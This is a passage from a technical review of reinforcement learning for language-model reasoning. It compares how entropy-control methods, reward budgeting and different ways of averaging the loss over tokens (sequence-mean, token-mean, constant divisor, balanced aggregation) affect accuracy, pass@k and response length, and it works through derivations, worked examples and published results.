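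A rollback also discards completed work. Generating the 512 trajectories for one step took 25 minutes on average after step 5, so abandoning ten steps would waste more than four hours of generation. The trigger needs settings for the window, two tolerances and the number of checks, and poor choices can make it fail to fire or fire needlessly. If entropy falls from 0.3 to 0.1 evenly over 200 updates, the drop within a ten-update window is only 0.01, and the trigger may never fire. A model that has learned all it can from its training questions may also show falling entropy and a flat reward, and the trigger would then roll it back for no benefit.

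## Whether higher entropy makes a better model

The methods in the previous section keep entropy from falling, which is worth doing only if a model with more entropy ends up better. Three studies of this question seem to conflict. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues held entropy near its starting level throughout training and got slightly better maths scores. Jia and colleagues raised entropy for the first half of a run and saw no lasting benefit. Yu and colleagues compared six training methods and found that their ranking by entropy did not match their ranking by accuracy.

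### Holding entropy at its starting level

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 maths problems, with four optimiser steps per batch and no KL penalty. Before training, the model's token entropy on 1,000 of the training prompts was 0.366. One run used Skywork's adaptive coefficient to target this value. Entropy dropped sharply at first, then climbed back and fluctuated around the target. Without the adaptive coefficient, entropy ended at 0.018.

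The run with the controller scored 34.0% on AIME 2024 (avg@64), against 31.4% for the run without it. A model can therefore keep improving without losing entropy, which counts against a strong reading of Cui and colleagues' curve, in which accuracy rises only if entropy falls. But the advantage almost disappears over all five maths benchmarks.

| Training | Final entropy | Maths, avg@64 | Maths, pass@64 | Coding, avg@64 |
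|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, four steps per batch | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 12.4 |
| With controller, target 0.2 | 0.197 | 43.1 | 72.1 | 7.2 |
| With controller, target 0.366 | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 | 6.3 |
| With Clip-Higher | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 | 5.9 |
| With Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 | 7.9 |
| Positive advantages only | 0.015 | 42.3 | 67.7 | 10.9 |
| Negative advantages only | 0.884 | 42.7 | 73.5 | 3.6 |
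| GRPO, one step per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 | 7.9 |

Average accuracy in maths stayed between 42% and 46% across runs whose final entropy varied sixtyfold. Pass@64 was lowest in the two runs with the least entropy but showed no clear trend above an entropy of about 0.1. Plain GRPO with one step per batch had a higher pass@64 than either run with the controller, so taking fewer steps per batch did at least as much for coverage as the bonus.

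Coding scores fell by half under the controller with the higher target. The model was trained only on maths, so the coding scores show how well its skills carry over. The rank correlation between entropy and the LiveCodeBench coding score was −0.89, while for IF-Eval, a test of instruction following, it was +0.63. When Jin and colleagues repeated the analysis with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the correlation went from +0.63 to −0.83 for IF-Eval and from +0.42 to −0.09 for AIME 2024.

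Sampling may explain part of the coding result. The evaluation sampled at temperature 1 without excluding improbable tokens. With these settings, a policy with more entropy picks unlikely tokens more often, and a single wrong token can break a program. If so, a lower temperature would recover some of the lost performance.

### Entropy and overconfidence

The effect on confidence is more consistent. Jin and colleagues compared the average log-probability per token of correct and incorrect answers. Before training, it was clearly higher for correct answers. GRPO raised both averages and narrowed the gap between them. An entropy coefficient of −0.001, which rewards low entropy, narrowed the gap further, while coefficients of 0.001 and 0.002 kept it wider. These runs differed only in the coefficient, so they are better evidence of an effect than the correlations with benchmark scores. GRPO also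 narrowed the gap in the Llama model.

They call this narrowing miscalibration, but the gap measures how well probability separates right answers from wrong ones. Strictly, calibration means that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that during GRPO training of Qwen3-8B, average confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the model was very confident even in wrong answers. Existing corrections improved calibration but lowered accuracy.

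### Which responses drive entropy down

Jin and colleagues attribute the fall in entropy mainly to tokens with positive advantages. A policy mostly samples tokens that already have high probability. A positive advantage raises that probability further, while a negative advantage moves probability to the alternatives. Two runs in the table support this, with entropy ending at 0.015 when training used only positive advantages and at 0.884 when it used only negative ones. In the Llama model, the values were 0.03 and 2.18.

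Entropy rises when training uses only failed responses, which seems to conflict with the earlier observation that the most extreme covariance values belong to rare tokens in failed responses. The effect of an update on entropy depends on the token's probability as well as the sign of the advantage. In the three-token example used for the covariance rule, the wrong token has a probability of 0.1, and failed samples cause about 90% of the fall in entropy (0.029 of 0.032, in units of the learning rate) because they push down a rare token. But the model was confident about most tokens in a failed response, and pushing those down raises entropy overall, even if a few rare tokens lower it.

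To control entropy, Jin and colleagues multiplied the loss of positive-advantage tokens by a weight between 0 and 1. The weight fell by 0.05 whenever entropy was below 0.2 and rose by 0.05 otherwise. This held entropy near the target, and the model averaged 45.7% in maths, the best of their runs but only 0.7 points above plain GRPO. On Llama, the method scored 21.6%, compared with 21.4% for plain GRPO with four steps per batch and 26.0% with one.

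They also removed the gradients of the same number of tokens as Clip-Cov does, but chose them at random from those with positive advantage. Average accuracy was 44.9%, practically the same as with Clip-Cov, but Clip-Cov's choice of tokens by covariance raised pass@64 from 73.1% to 75.8%.

A second apparent conflict arises because two studies tested the covariance rule differently. Jin and colleagues found that the covariance correlated only weakly with the change in entropy at each step, although the rule did well in the earlier test by Yu and colleagues. Yu's team used the actual logit changes, whereas Jin's team estimated them from the advantages. That estimate assumes plain gradient steps, but AdamW rescales every step, so advantages alone poorly predict how one AdamW step will change entropy.

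### A temporary bonus

Jia and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO in three runs: one without an entropy bonus, one that added 0.01 times the entropy to the loss objective, and one that added the same amount to the reward. After 500 steps, all three continued without a bonus for another 500. Both bonuses raised entropy while they were active. After the bonuses were removed, those two runs lagged behind the baseline at first, but their entropy and accuracy then returned to its course.

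This result rules out the possibility that extra exploration early in training leads the policy to better solutions that it then keeps. It does not test a bonus that stays on. Once the bonus is removed, the reward lowers entropy again, as the covariance rule predicts, so a return to the baseline is expected. The comparison also measured accuracy with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so any extra variety could not have affected the score.

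This is therefore consistent with the AIME result of Jin and colleagues. They kept the controller on for the whole run and took four steps per batch, and taking that many steps makes entropy fall quickly. Jia and colleagues took one step per batch, so they had less entropy collapse to prevent.

### Reward budgeting

The remedy that Jia and colleagues propose instead leaves entropy alone. They argue that plateaus come from updates that sharpen the policy too strongly. Weakening all updates is no solution, because in their tests it delayed the plateau but also lowered the final score. *Reward budgeting* therefore sharpens most on prompts where successes are rare, and less with each additional correct response. Each prompt has a total reward of 1, which its correct responses share equally. With $k$ correct responses out of $G$, the advantages are

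$$A_{\text{correct}}=\frac1k-\frac1G,\qquad A_{\text{wrong}}=-\frac1G$$

As in GRPO, a group contributes nothing if its responses are all right or all wrong. For groups of eight, the two methods compare as follows:

| Correct responses | Budgeting, correct | Budgeting, wrong | GRPO, correct | GRPO, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | −0.125 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.125 | −0.125 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
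| 7 | 0.018 | −0.125 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

In GRPO, the distance between right and wrong responses is about 3.0 whether one response succeeds or seven do. With budgeting, the distance shrinks from 1 when one response succeeds to 0.14 when seven do.

For rewards of 1 or 0, one can work out what the method maximises. Let $p$ be the probability of a correct response. The average gradient of the log-probability is $\nabla\log p$ over correct responses and $\nabla\log(1-p)$ over wrong ones, so a group with $k$ correct responses contributes on average

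$$\frac{G-k}{G}\big(\nabla\log p-\nabla\log(1-p)\big)=\frac{G-k}{G}\cdot\frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)}$$

Averaging $(G-k)/G$ over $k$, and leaving out the groups that contribute nothing, gives $(1-p)-(1-p)^G$. The expected update is therefore

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^{G-1}}{p}\,\nabla p=\nabla\sum_{m=1}^{G-1}\frac{1-(1-p)^m}{m}$$

Each numerator is pass@m for that problem, the chance that at least one of $m$ attempts succeeds. With groups of eight, reward budgeting maximises pass@1 plus half of pass@2, a third of pass@3 and so on up to a seventh of pass@7. The factor in front of $\nabla p$ is 5.2 for a problem the model solves 10% of the time and 1.1 for one it solves 90% of the time. The result assumes on-policy samples and no clipping.

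On Qwen3-8B, reward budgeting raised the average over five benchmarks from 59.9% to 66.5% with GRPO and from 61.9% to 66.6% with DAPO. It also improved four other methods on that model by 3.2 to 4.9 points. On Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, it raised pass@8 by 2.9 to 5.8 points. Removing the KL penalty hardly changed the gain with GRPO. Entropy was mostly lower with budgeting, so these improvements did not require higher entropy.

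The size of the gains is less certain than their direction. Each configuration had only one training seed, and the largest gains on AIME, 10 points, correspond to three problems out of 30. The stated procedure averages each AIME score over eight responses, which would rarely give a whole number of problems. Yet all the AIME scores for Qwen3-8B correspond to whole numbers, so they may be noisier than eight-response averages would be.

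The objective depends only on $p$, so it doesn't reward keeping two different correct answers rather than one. It may still slow the loss of the rarer answer, because updates are small once most responses are correct.

### What the entropy consists of

Yu and colleagues argue that a single entropy value mixes uncertainty worth keeping with uncertainty worth losing. They start from the split of sequence entropy by outcome in the first section, and then divide the entropy of correct responses with valid reasoning once more:

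$$H_{\text{valid}}=H_{\text{strategy}}+\mathbb{E}\big[H_{\text{wording}\,\mid\,\text{strategy}}\big]$$

Suppose a problem has four equally common strategies and the wording of each has an entropy of 20 nats. The total entropy is $\log 4+20\approx 21.4$ nats. Losing three of the strategies removes only 1.4 nats, while halving the entropy of the wording removes 10 nats and keeps all four strategies. The effective number of strategies, $\exp(H_{\text{strategy}})$, is more relevant here because it excludes variation in wording.

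The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, trained on 8,000 problems. The table shows each 7B model's accuracy on MATH500 with greedy decoding. It also shows the share of the original effective number of strategies that each model kept, measured on a separate set of prompts.

| Method | Accuracy | Pass@64 | Strategies kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.0 | 94.8 | 100 |
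| GRPO | 71.8 | 93.0 | 89.6 |
| DAPO | 77.2 | 92.6 | 88.8 |
| KL-Cov | 68.6 | 94.0 | 92.3 |
| EP-GRPO | 73.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 |
| GTPO | 71.0 | 89.6 | 85.9 |
| Clip-Cov, before it failed | 72.8 | – | 93.5 |

EP-GRPO is a GRPO variant that uses token entropy to decide how much credit each token gets. Among the five methods with a pass@64 score, ranking by strategies kept gives the same order as ranking by pass@64. At 3B, the rank correlation over six methods was 0.81. Ranking by accuracy gives a different order, with DAPO first although it kept fewer strategies than most. With so few methods, this is suggestive at best, and Yu and colleagues call it exploratory.

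They also found higher token entropy in failed responses than in successful ones at all 12 endpoints they compared. To check whether hard questions caused this, they compared right and wrong answers to the same questions. The difference remained, and the confidence interval excluded equality in 10 of the 12 cases. High measured entropy may therefore mostly reflect errors. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) reports that, in training on few examples, several methods kept entropy at a moderate level but scored well below the paper's own method, which imitates how entropy changes over time in general-domain training.

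The MATH500 accuracy of the 7B Clip-Cov run, described in the first section, fell from 60.8% to 0.2%. The results table gives 72.8% for the same last checkpoint before the fall, so the accuracy at that point is uncertain. In most updates around the failure, the rewards gave no signal and Clip-Cov's filter had no tokens to act on. Clip-Cov only removes gradients, so it cannot help a policy whose responses all fail. Response length and the share of answers in the required format both showed the problem, but entropy alone would have been a poor warning.

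The study is limited by its use of one seed, one model family, and LoRA training for a single pass through the data. LoRA adjusts small added matrices instead of all the weights, so training all the weights might preserve more or fewer strategies. A language model judged which solutions were valid, though people audited how solutions were grouped into strategies.

### When variety pays

For a single problem with success probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) stress in *What pass@k Cannot Measure* that pass@k therefore cannot measure variety among correct answers. If a policy shifts all the probability of one correct answer to another, pass@k stays the same for every $k$.

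Higher entropy did not make a better model in an experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on grade-school maths, with three seeds per method. GRPO lowered token entropy by 0.055, while fine-tuning the model on its own shortest correct answers raised it by 0.028. GRPO's correct solutions were also less varied, with 15% fewer distinct three-word sequences. Yet the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32) was 96.9% for GRPO and 97.2% for fine-tuning, a difference within the noise. Single-attempt accuracy was 63.4% for GRPO and 57.1% for fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model was less accurate than before training.

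Variety affects pass@k when different strategies solve different problems. Suppose one strategy solves 80% of problems, another solves only the remaining 20%, and the policy chooses between them without regard to the problem. With even odds, pass@1 is 50% and pass@64 is practically 100%. If training raises the first strategy's share to 99%, pass@1 rises to 79%, but pass@64 falls to 89%, because all 64 attempts often use the first strategy.

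Liu (2026) proves in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* that if each strategy is the only one that solves some problems, and the policy uses the same mixture of strategies for every problem, then every gain in average accuracy lowers the success rate on some problem. At large $k$, pass@k falls below its starting value only if the losses also reach the hardest problems. The theorem is narrower than the title suggests, because a real model can learn which strategy suits each problem. Liu also proves that if every problem had its own separate policy, training with exact gradients would not lower any success rate.

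Experiments show both losses and gains in coverage. According to Rath and colleagues, Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained with six RLVR algorithms beat their base models with few attempts but fell behind between tens and hundreds of attempts. *What Broke & Why* reports a fall in pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%, which would be a difference of one problem on a 30-question test. In hardware coding, *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* (2026) reports that pass@1, pass@5 and pass@10 all rose, although ten attempts may be too few to reveal a loss.

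*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that, within one run, some problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, while others became unsolvable later. Pass@256 measures only the net effect. The early gains conflict with Liu's conclusion that reinforcement learning cannot widen the range of problems a model can solve, though less than it seems. A problem that the base model has a 0.5% chance of solving per attempt still has a 28% chance of no success in 256 attempts, so some of the "new" problems may have been within the base model's reach.

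Jin and colleagues report another apparent counterexample, in which plain GRPO raised average pass@64 in maths from 68.4% to 71.3%. The gain came entirely from AIME 2025, where GRPO solved seven more of the 30 problems, and they had used that benchmark to select checkpoints. The average over the other benchmarks fell. On MATH500, pass@64 dropped from 95.6% to 90.8%, in line with the 7B results of Yu and colleagues.

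Lost entropy does not fully explain lost coverage, because sampling at a higher temperature restores the entropy but not all of the coverage. Added randomness cannot bring back a strategy that the policy almost never produces. Rath and colleagues report that when Yue's team raised the temperature to match the base model's entropy, the gap in pass@k narrowed but did not close. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) describes a similar test with agents that work in a computer terminal. The training method that left the highest entropy did not have the best pass@16, and raising the temperature to match the best method's entropy did not reproduce its advantage.

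Whether an entropy bonus helps during training depends on the task. In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) counted the distinct correct solutions to 200 problems from each of four tasks and measured how the bonus changed pass@8.

| Task | Correct solutions per problem | Change in pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 1.5 | −9.0% |
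| Maths | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown with three numbers | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

Pass@8 doesn't reward variety itself, so the number of correct solutions probably matters because probability moved away from the model's most likely answer lands on another correct one more often when there are many. With a single correct solution, nearly all of it lands on errors. The four tasks also differ in other ways, so the number of solutions may not be the only cause. Difficulty within a task probably matters too. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that sharpening helps on easy prompts, while prompts at the edge of the model's ability need their entropy preserved, so one entropy coefficient does not suit all prompts.

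Gai and colleagues therefore treat right and wrong answers differently:

$$A'_i=\begin{cases}A_i-\gamma_p\log\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x) & \text{if } y_i \text{ is correct}\\ A_i+\gamma_n\log\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x) & \text{if } y_i \text{ is wrong}\end{cases}$$

The Countdown experiments used $\gamma_p=0.03$ to scale the bonus for correct answers and $\gamma_n=0.01$ to scale the penalty for wrong ones. Less likely correct answers gain more: one with a log-probability of −40 gains 1.2, while one with −20 gains 0.6. A wrong answer with −40 loses 0.4. On maths benchmarks, pass@1 improved by 0.2 to 2.9 points over GRPO, and pass@64 by 0.5 to 6.7. A bonus on all responses helped only on Countdown, and a penalty on all responses helped only in maths. Like the reward form of the entropy bonus, this adjustment can favour long correct answers.

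## Averaging the training loss over tokens

In GRPO every token of a response carries the same advantage. The token weight $w_{i,t}$, which the first section left open, therefore decides how much a long response counts compared with a short one. Published methods use three different weights. With $G$ responses per prompt, $T_i$ tokens in response $i$ and a fixed number $C$, they are

$$w^{\text{seq}}_{i,t}=\frac{1}{G\,T_i},\qquad w^{\text{tok}}_{i,t}=\frac{1}{\sum_{j=1}^{G}T_j},\qquad w^{\text{const}}_{i,t}=\frac{1}{G\,C}$$

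The original GRPO uses the *sequence-mean loss*, which averages over the tokens of each response and then over responses. *DAPO* uses the *token-mean loss*, which averages over all tokens of the group at once. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed the *constant-divisor loss* in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* as part of Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right".

### What each team wanted to fix

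The DAPO team objected to sequence-mean because it gives less weight to each token in a long response. The model therefore learns less from good reasoning that happens to be long, and training penalises long failures, which often contain gibberish and repeated words, too weakly. The team wanted training to encourage or discourage a pattern equally strongly regardless of the response's length. *Learning When to Think* (2026) adopts token-mean because its model chooses between brief and long answers, and sequence-mean would weaken learning in the long mode, which handles the hardest problems.

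Liu and colleagues started from a different observation. During the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, responses kept getting longer, and many researchers took this as a sign of developing reasoning skills. Liu and colleagues suspected that the division by $T_i$ caused part of the growth. The gradient of the expected reward contains no such division:

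$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R]=\mathbb{E}\Big[(R-b)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $b$ is a baseline that doesn't depend on the response. The group's average reward depends slightly on the response, but this only multiplies the gradient by $(G-1)/G$. Dividing by a constant, such as the maximum response length, also changes only the gradient's scale.

They also found the division by response length in five open-source PPO implementations, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it. They suspect the habit comes from pretraining, where every sequence fills the same context length, so taking the mean divides by a constant. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists seven other methods that leave out the division.

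Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, because this division gives very easy and very hard questions more weight than they would otherwise have. For a group of eight responses, the absolute advantages with the division add up to 5.3 when one response is correct and to 8 when four are. Without it, the sums are 1.75 and 4. The division therefore raises the weight of the hard question from 44% to 66% of the weight of the question with four correct responses. *What Broke & Why* claims that very easy and very hard questions get larger advantages than questions the model solves half the time, but this is true only of the rare response in a group, not of the group as a whole. Because Dr. GRPO makes both changes at once, comparing it with GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of length.

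### Four responses under three weights

Suppose a group has two correct responses, of 100 and 400 tokens, each with an advantage of +1, and two wrong ones, of 100 and 1,000 tokens, each with an advantage of −1. The table shows the weight of each token, in thousandths, and each response's share of the total weight. The constant divisor is 1,000.

| Response | Sequence-mean, token weight | Sequence-mean, share | Token-mean, token weight | Constant divisor, token weight | Share under both |
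|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | 2.5 | 25% | 0.625 | 0.25 | 6.25% |
| Correct, 400 tokens | 0.625 | 25% | 0.625 | 0.25 | 25% |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | 2.5 | 25% | 0.625 | 0.25 | 6.25% |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | 0.25 | 25% | 0.625 | 0.25 | 62.5% |

With sequence-mean, a token in the long wrong response has a tenth the weight of a token in the short one, but correct and wrong responses each have half of the total weight. Token-mean gives every token the same weight, so wrong responses have 69% of the total.

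The constant divisor produces exactly the same shares as token-mean. Within one group the two differ only in scale, here by a factor of 2.5. (Without the division by the standard deviation, the advantages in Dr. GRPO would be ±0.5, which halves every term again.)

The difference appears when groups have different total lengths. If another prompt has four responses of 100 tokens each, DAPO's formula gives each of those tokens a weight of 1/400, four times the weight of tokens in the first group. The constant divisor gives every token in both groups a weight of 1/4,000. Similarly, if average response length grows from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens during training, token weights fall tenfold under token-mean but don't change under a constant divisor. Such a gradual change should matter little, because AdamW rescales its steps by recent gradient sizes.

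The token-mean divisor also depends on how the software splits up a batch. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a report on a medical reasoning model, notes that its training code averaged over the local batch only, so results varied slightly with the local batch size. If one device held 1,600 tokens and another 400, each token on the second would count four times as much.

### The effect on length

Sequence-mean multiplies each response's gradient by $1/T$. Averaged over many samples, with the advantages held fixed, the update is

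$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{A(y)}{T(y)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]=\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{A(y)}{T(y)}\Big]$$

The effect on training is the same as replacing $A$ with $A/T$ for each response. In the example, this gives 0.01 and 0.0025 for the correct responses, and −0.01 and −0.001 for the wrong ones. Training therefore favours the short correct response over the long one, and the long wrong response over the short one, although the checker scored each pair equally. Liu and colleagues predict both effects.

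Dividing the loss by a constant creates neither preference, and token-mean averaging nearly avoids both. A long response increases its own group's divisor, but this has little effect when the average covers many responses.

*What Broke & Why* attributes the bias to "how the loss is averaged over tokens". In the formulas, the bias comes from the sequence-mean loss, where each response has its own divisor, but the quoted phrase is easy to misread as a criticism of the token-mean loss.

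Average length can still change when all tokens have equal weight. *Cliff* (2026) derives that the update lengthens responses only if correct responses are longer than wrong ones. In the example, the sum of advantage times length is $100+400-100-1{,}000=-600$, so responses get shorter. *Cliff* concludes that a model cannot gain reward by writing more unless longer answers are correct more often. The derivation gives every token in a response the full advantage, so the conclusion doesn't apply to sequence-mean.

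We can estimate how the weights affect average length by treating the four responses as the whole distribution, each with a probability of 1/4. An idealised update multiplies each probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's weighted advantage. Average length then changes in proportion to the covariance between weighted advantage and length. For each percentage point of accuracy gained, average length falls by 3 tokens with equal token weights but by only 0.5 with sequence-mean. With equal weights, the update shifts probability from wrong responses, which average 550 tokens, to correct ones, which average 250. Sequence-mean does this too, but it also shifts probability from the 100-token failure to the 1,000-token one.

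Sequence-mean does not always lengthen responses, however. If correct and wrong responses have the same spread of lengths, the correct ones get shorter, the wrong ones get longer, and the average length stays the same. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) judges the bias to be minor in GRPO because correct and wrong responses contribute about equally to the gradient. The paper also predicts that responses shorten when accuracy is high and lengthen when it is low. This prediction doesn't follow for GRPO, because the advantages in a group sum to zero at any accuracy. The paper focuses on GSPO, which the next section covers.

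In some tasks the bias matters because it makes outputs too short. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) trains a vision model to find many objects in an image, so a longer output lists more objects. Early in training, short outputs were more likely to have positive advantages, and sequence-mean gave their tokens extra weight, which pushed the model to report fewer objects. *Falcon Perception-HD* switched to a constant divisor, which removes the extra weight, but training still favours short outputs as long as they score better.

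### Measured lengths

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition maths problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Responses grew longer as the reward rose under both methods, but after the reward levelled off they kept growing only under GRPO. On five maths benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave substantially shorter wrong answers than the one trained with GRPO. In a Llama-3.2-3B model with extra maths pretraining, GRPO again raised length and accuracy together, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth in length.

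These results fit the prediction, though the change in how Dr. GRPO weights questions may have contributed. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Dr. GRPO for 27 hours on eight A100 GPUs, and the model scored 43.3% on AIME 2024. They compared it with other teams' models rather than with a matching GRPO run, so the score shows only that a model can do well without the division.

They compared the average length, in characters, of responses from DeepSeek-R1-Zero and its base model. The results suggest that the bias explains little of the growth in length that first made them suspicious.

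| Responses | Base model | R1-Zero | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 times |
| Wrong | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 times |

Wrong and correct responses grew by almost the same factor. If dividing by length had caused most of this growth, wrong responses should have grown much more. The comparison is rough, because it leaves out truncated responses and the questions that R1-Zero gets wrong are harder than those the base model got wrong. Still, the bias favours short correct responses, so the eightfold increase in the length of correct responses must have another cause.

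Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) compared sequence-mean and token-mean training in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*. Sequence-mean training was unstable on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, where wrong responses became much longer than correct ones, but it was stable on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

They attribute the difference to how much length varies among responses to the same prompt. Over the first ten training steps, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 1.10 for the base model and 0.45 for the distilled one, which already writes long chains of reasoning for almost every question. Variation between prompts was similar for the two models, at 0.45 and 0.50. Their explanation agrees with the formula, because sequence-mean distorts the comparison between two responses only when their lengths differ.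 But they compared only two models, so other differences between the models could also be responsible.

A failed replication in the same study supports the idea that long failures are a useful training signal. Group Filtered Policy Optimization aims to reduce length by sampling a larger group of responses and training on only some of them, such as the shortest. Nohara and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt and kept the 8 shortest, but both models produced longer responses than with ordinary token-mean training, especially late in training. The researchers suspect that the filter removed the long failures that training would otherwise have discouraged. The filter sets the weight of long responses to zero, whereas sequence-mean averaging only reduces it.

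Token-mean does not by itself stop answers from getting longer either. In the main experiments of Nohara and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base trained with token-mean wrote over 12,000 tokens per answer on AIME 2024 and scored 19.5%. The best run with an explicit length penalty in the reward scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per answer.

An experiment by Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, gives an indirect estimate of the size of the bias. They trained one copy of a distilled 1.5B model on only the correct responses in each group and another on only the wrong ones. With sequence-mean averaging, training on wrong responses alone should favour long answers, so a tighter token limit at test time should hurt that model more. Reducing the limit from 32,768 to 8,192 tokens lowered its AIME 2024 score by 5.3 points, compared with 3.8 for the model trained on correct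 responses.

When they repeated the training with Liu and colleagues' variant, the losses were 4.9 and 3.7 points. The difference between the two models shrank only from 1.5 to 1.2 points, so most of it must come from something other than the division by length. Switching to the variant changed no score by more than 1.8 points.

The DAPO paper reports that averaging the loss over tokens made response length grow more healthily and training more stable, but raised the 32B model's AIME 2024 score only from 41 to 42. The model was already being trained with a penalty on overlong responses, which had dealt with part of the same problem.

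### Balancing right and wrong

With equal token weights, wrong responses had 69% of the total weight in the worked example. *EviRover* (2026), which trains an agent to inspect images and search the web, treats such an imbalance as a reason to avoid token-mean. An agent's failed attempts are often long because it repeats searches and inspections. The paper shows that the total weight of correct responses minus that of wrong ones, before dividing by the number of tokens, is

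$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}T_iA_i=G\,\operatorname{Cov}(T,A)$$

In the example, the covariance is −150, which gives the −600 found above. *EviRover* also calculates the effective number of responses in an update as $G/(1+\text{CV}^2)$, where CV is the coefficient of variation of the lengths. For the four responses in the example, this number is only 2.2 because the longest dominates.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise in *Balanced Aggregation*. Their method averages over all tokens of the correct responses, does the same for the wrong ones, and weights the two averages by the number of responses in each set. Let $\phi_{i,t}$ be the clipped objective of one token, and let $m_+$ and $m_-$ be its averages over the tokens of correct and wrong responses. With $k$ correct responses, the method maximises

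$$J_{\text{BA}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{k\,m_++(G-k)\,m_-}{G}\right],\qquad m_\pm=\frac{1}{N_\pm}\sum_{i\in S_\pm,\ t\le T_i}\phi_{i,t}$$

$S_+$ and $S_-$ are the sets of correct and wrong responses, which contain $N_+$ and $N_-$ tokens. The average length of the correct responses is $\bar T_+ = N_+/k$, and $\bar T_-$ is the average length of the wrong ones. The formula gives each token a weight of $1/(G\bar T_+)$ in a correct response and $1/(G\bar T_-)$ in a wrong one. This is sequence-mean with each response's own length replaced by the average length of the responses that share its outcome.

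In the example, the averages are 250 and 550 tokens, so each token has a weight of 0.001 in correct responses and 0.00045 in wrong ones. Correct and wrong responses each get half of the total weight, and the loss does not favour long failures over short ones. If only one response in a group is correct, its length is the average, so the method treats it as sequence-mean does. Rewards other than 1 and 0 need a more general version that weights lengths by advantages.

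It is less clear that the imbalance needs correcting. Let $c_+$ and $c_-$ be any fixed positive token weights for correct and wrong responses, and $p$ the probability of a correct response. For samples from the current policy, the average gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[c\,A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\big(c_+A_++c_-|A_-|\big)\nabla_\theta\,p$$

because raising the probability of correct responses and lowering that of wrong ones are the same change. On average, then, equal and balanced weights push in the same direction on each prompt. They differ in how strongly they push and in how noisy the update is. The argument weakens when training takes several steps on one batch, since the later steps repeatedly push down the same sampled failures, and clipping removes some gradients but not others.

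In *Balanced Aggregation*, the plotted loss during training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed well above zero under token-mean but close to zero under sequence-mean and balanced aggregation. Huang and colleagues take the positive token-mean loss as confirmation of the bias. But while the importance ratios are near 1, the token-mean loss is $-\sum_i T_iA_i/\sum_i T_i$, which is 0.375 in the worked example, and the other two losses are zero by construction. The positive loss therefore confirms that wrong responses were longer, but not that training suffered.

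The benchmark scores are more informative. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-1.7B on two sets of maths problems, DAPO-17k and Polaris, for 500 steps, with 16 responses per prompt. They followed DAPO in everything except how they averaged the loss. The table gives average accuracy over six maths and coding benchmarks, at the best point during training and at the last step.

| Model and training set | Sequence-mean, best / last | Token-mean, best / last | Balanced, best / last |
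|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8 / 34.5 | 36.0 / 33.6 | 36.3 / 34.2 |
| 7B, Polaris | 34.1 / 31.7 | 35.4 / 32.9 | 34.2 / 33.2 |
| 1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5 / 44.8 | 48.8 / 43.6 | 49.3 / 47.0 |
| 1.7B, Polaris | 48.1 / 46.1 | 48.4 / 43.5 | 48.8 / 46.4 |

The best scores, averaged over the four settings, are nearly equal at 41.9% for sequence-mean, 42.1% for token-mean and 42.2% for balanced aggregation. At the last step the averages are 39.3%, 38.4% and 40.2%, so balanced aggregation mainly reduced the decline late in training. The largest single gain, 2.2 points over sequence-mean, came from the 1.7B model on DAPO-17k. The results have no error bars, and a lead of about one point could be noise.

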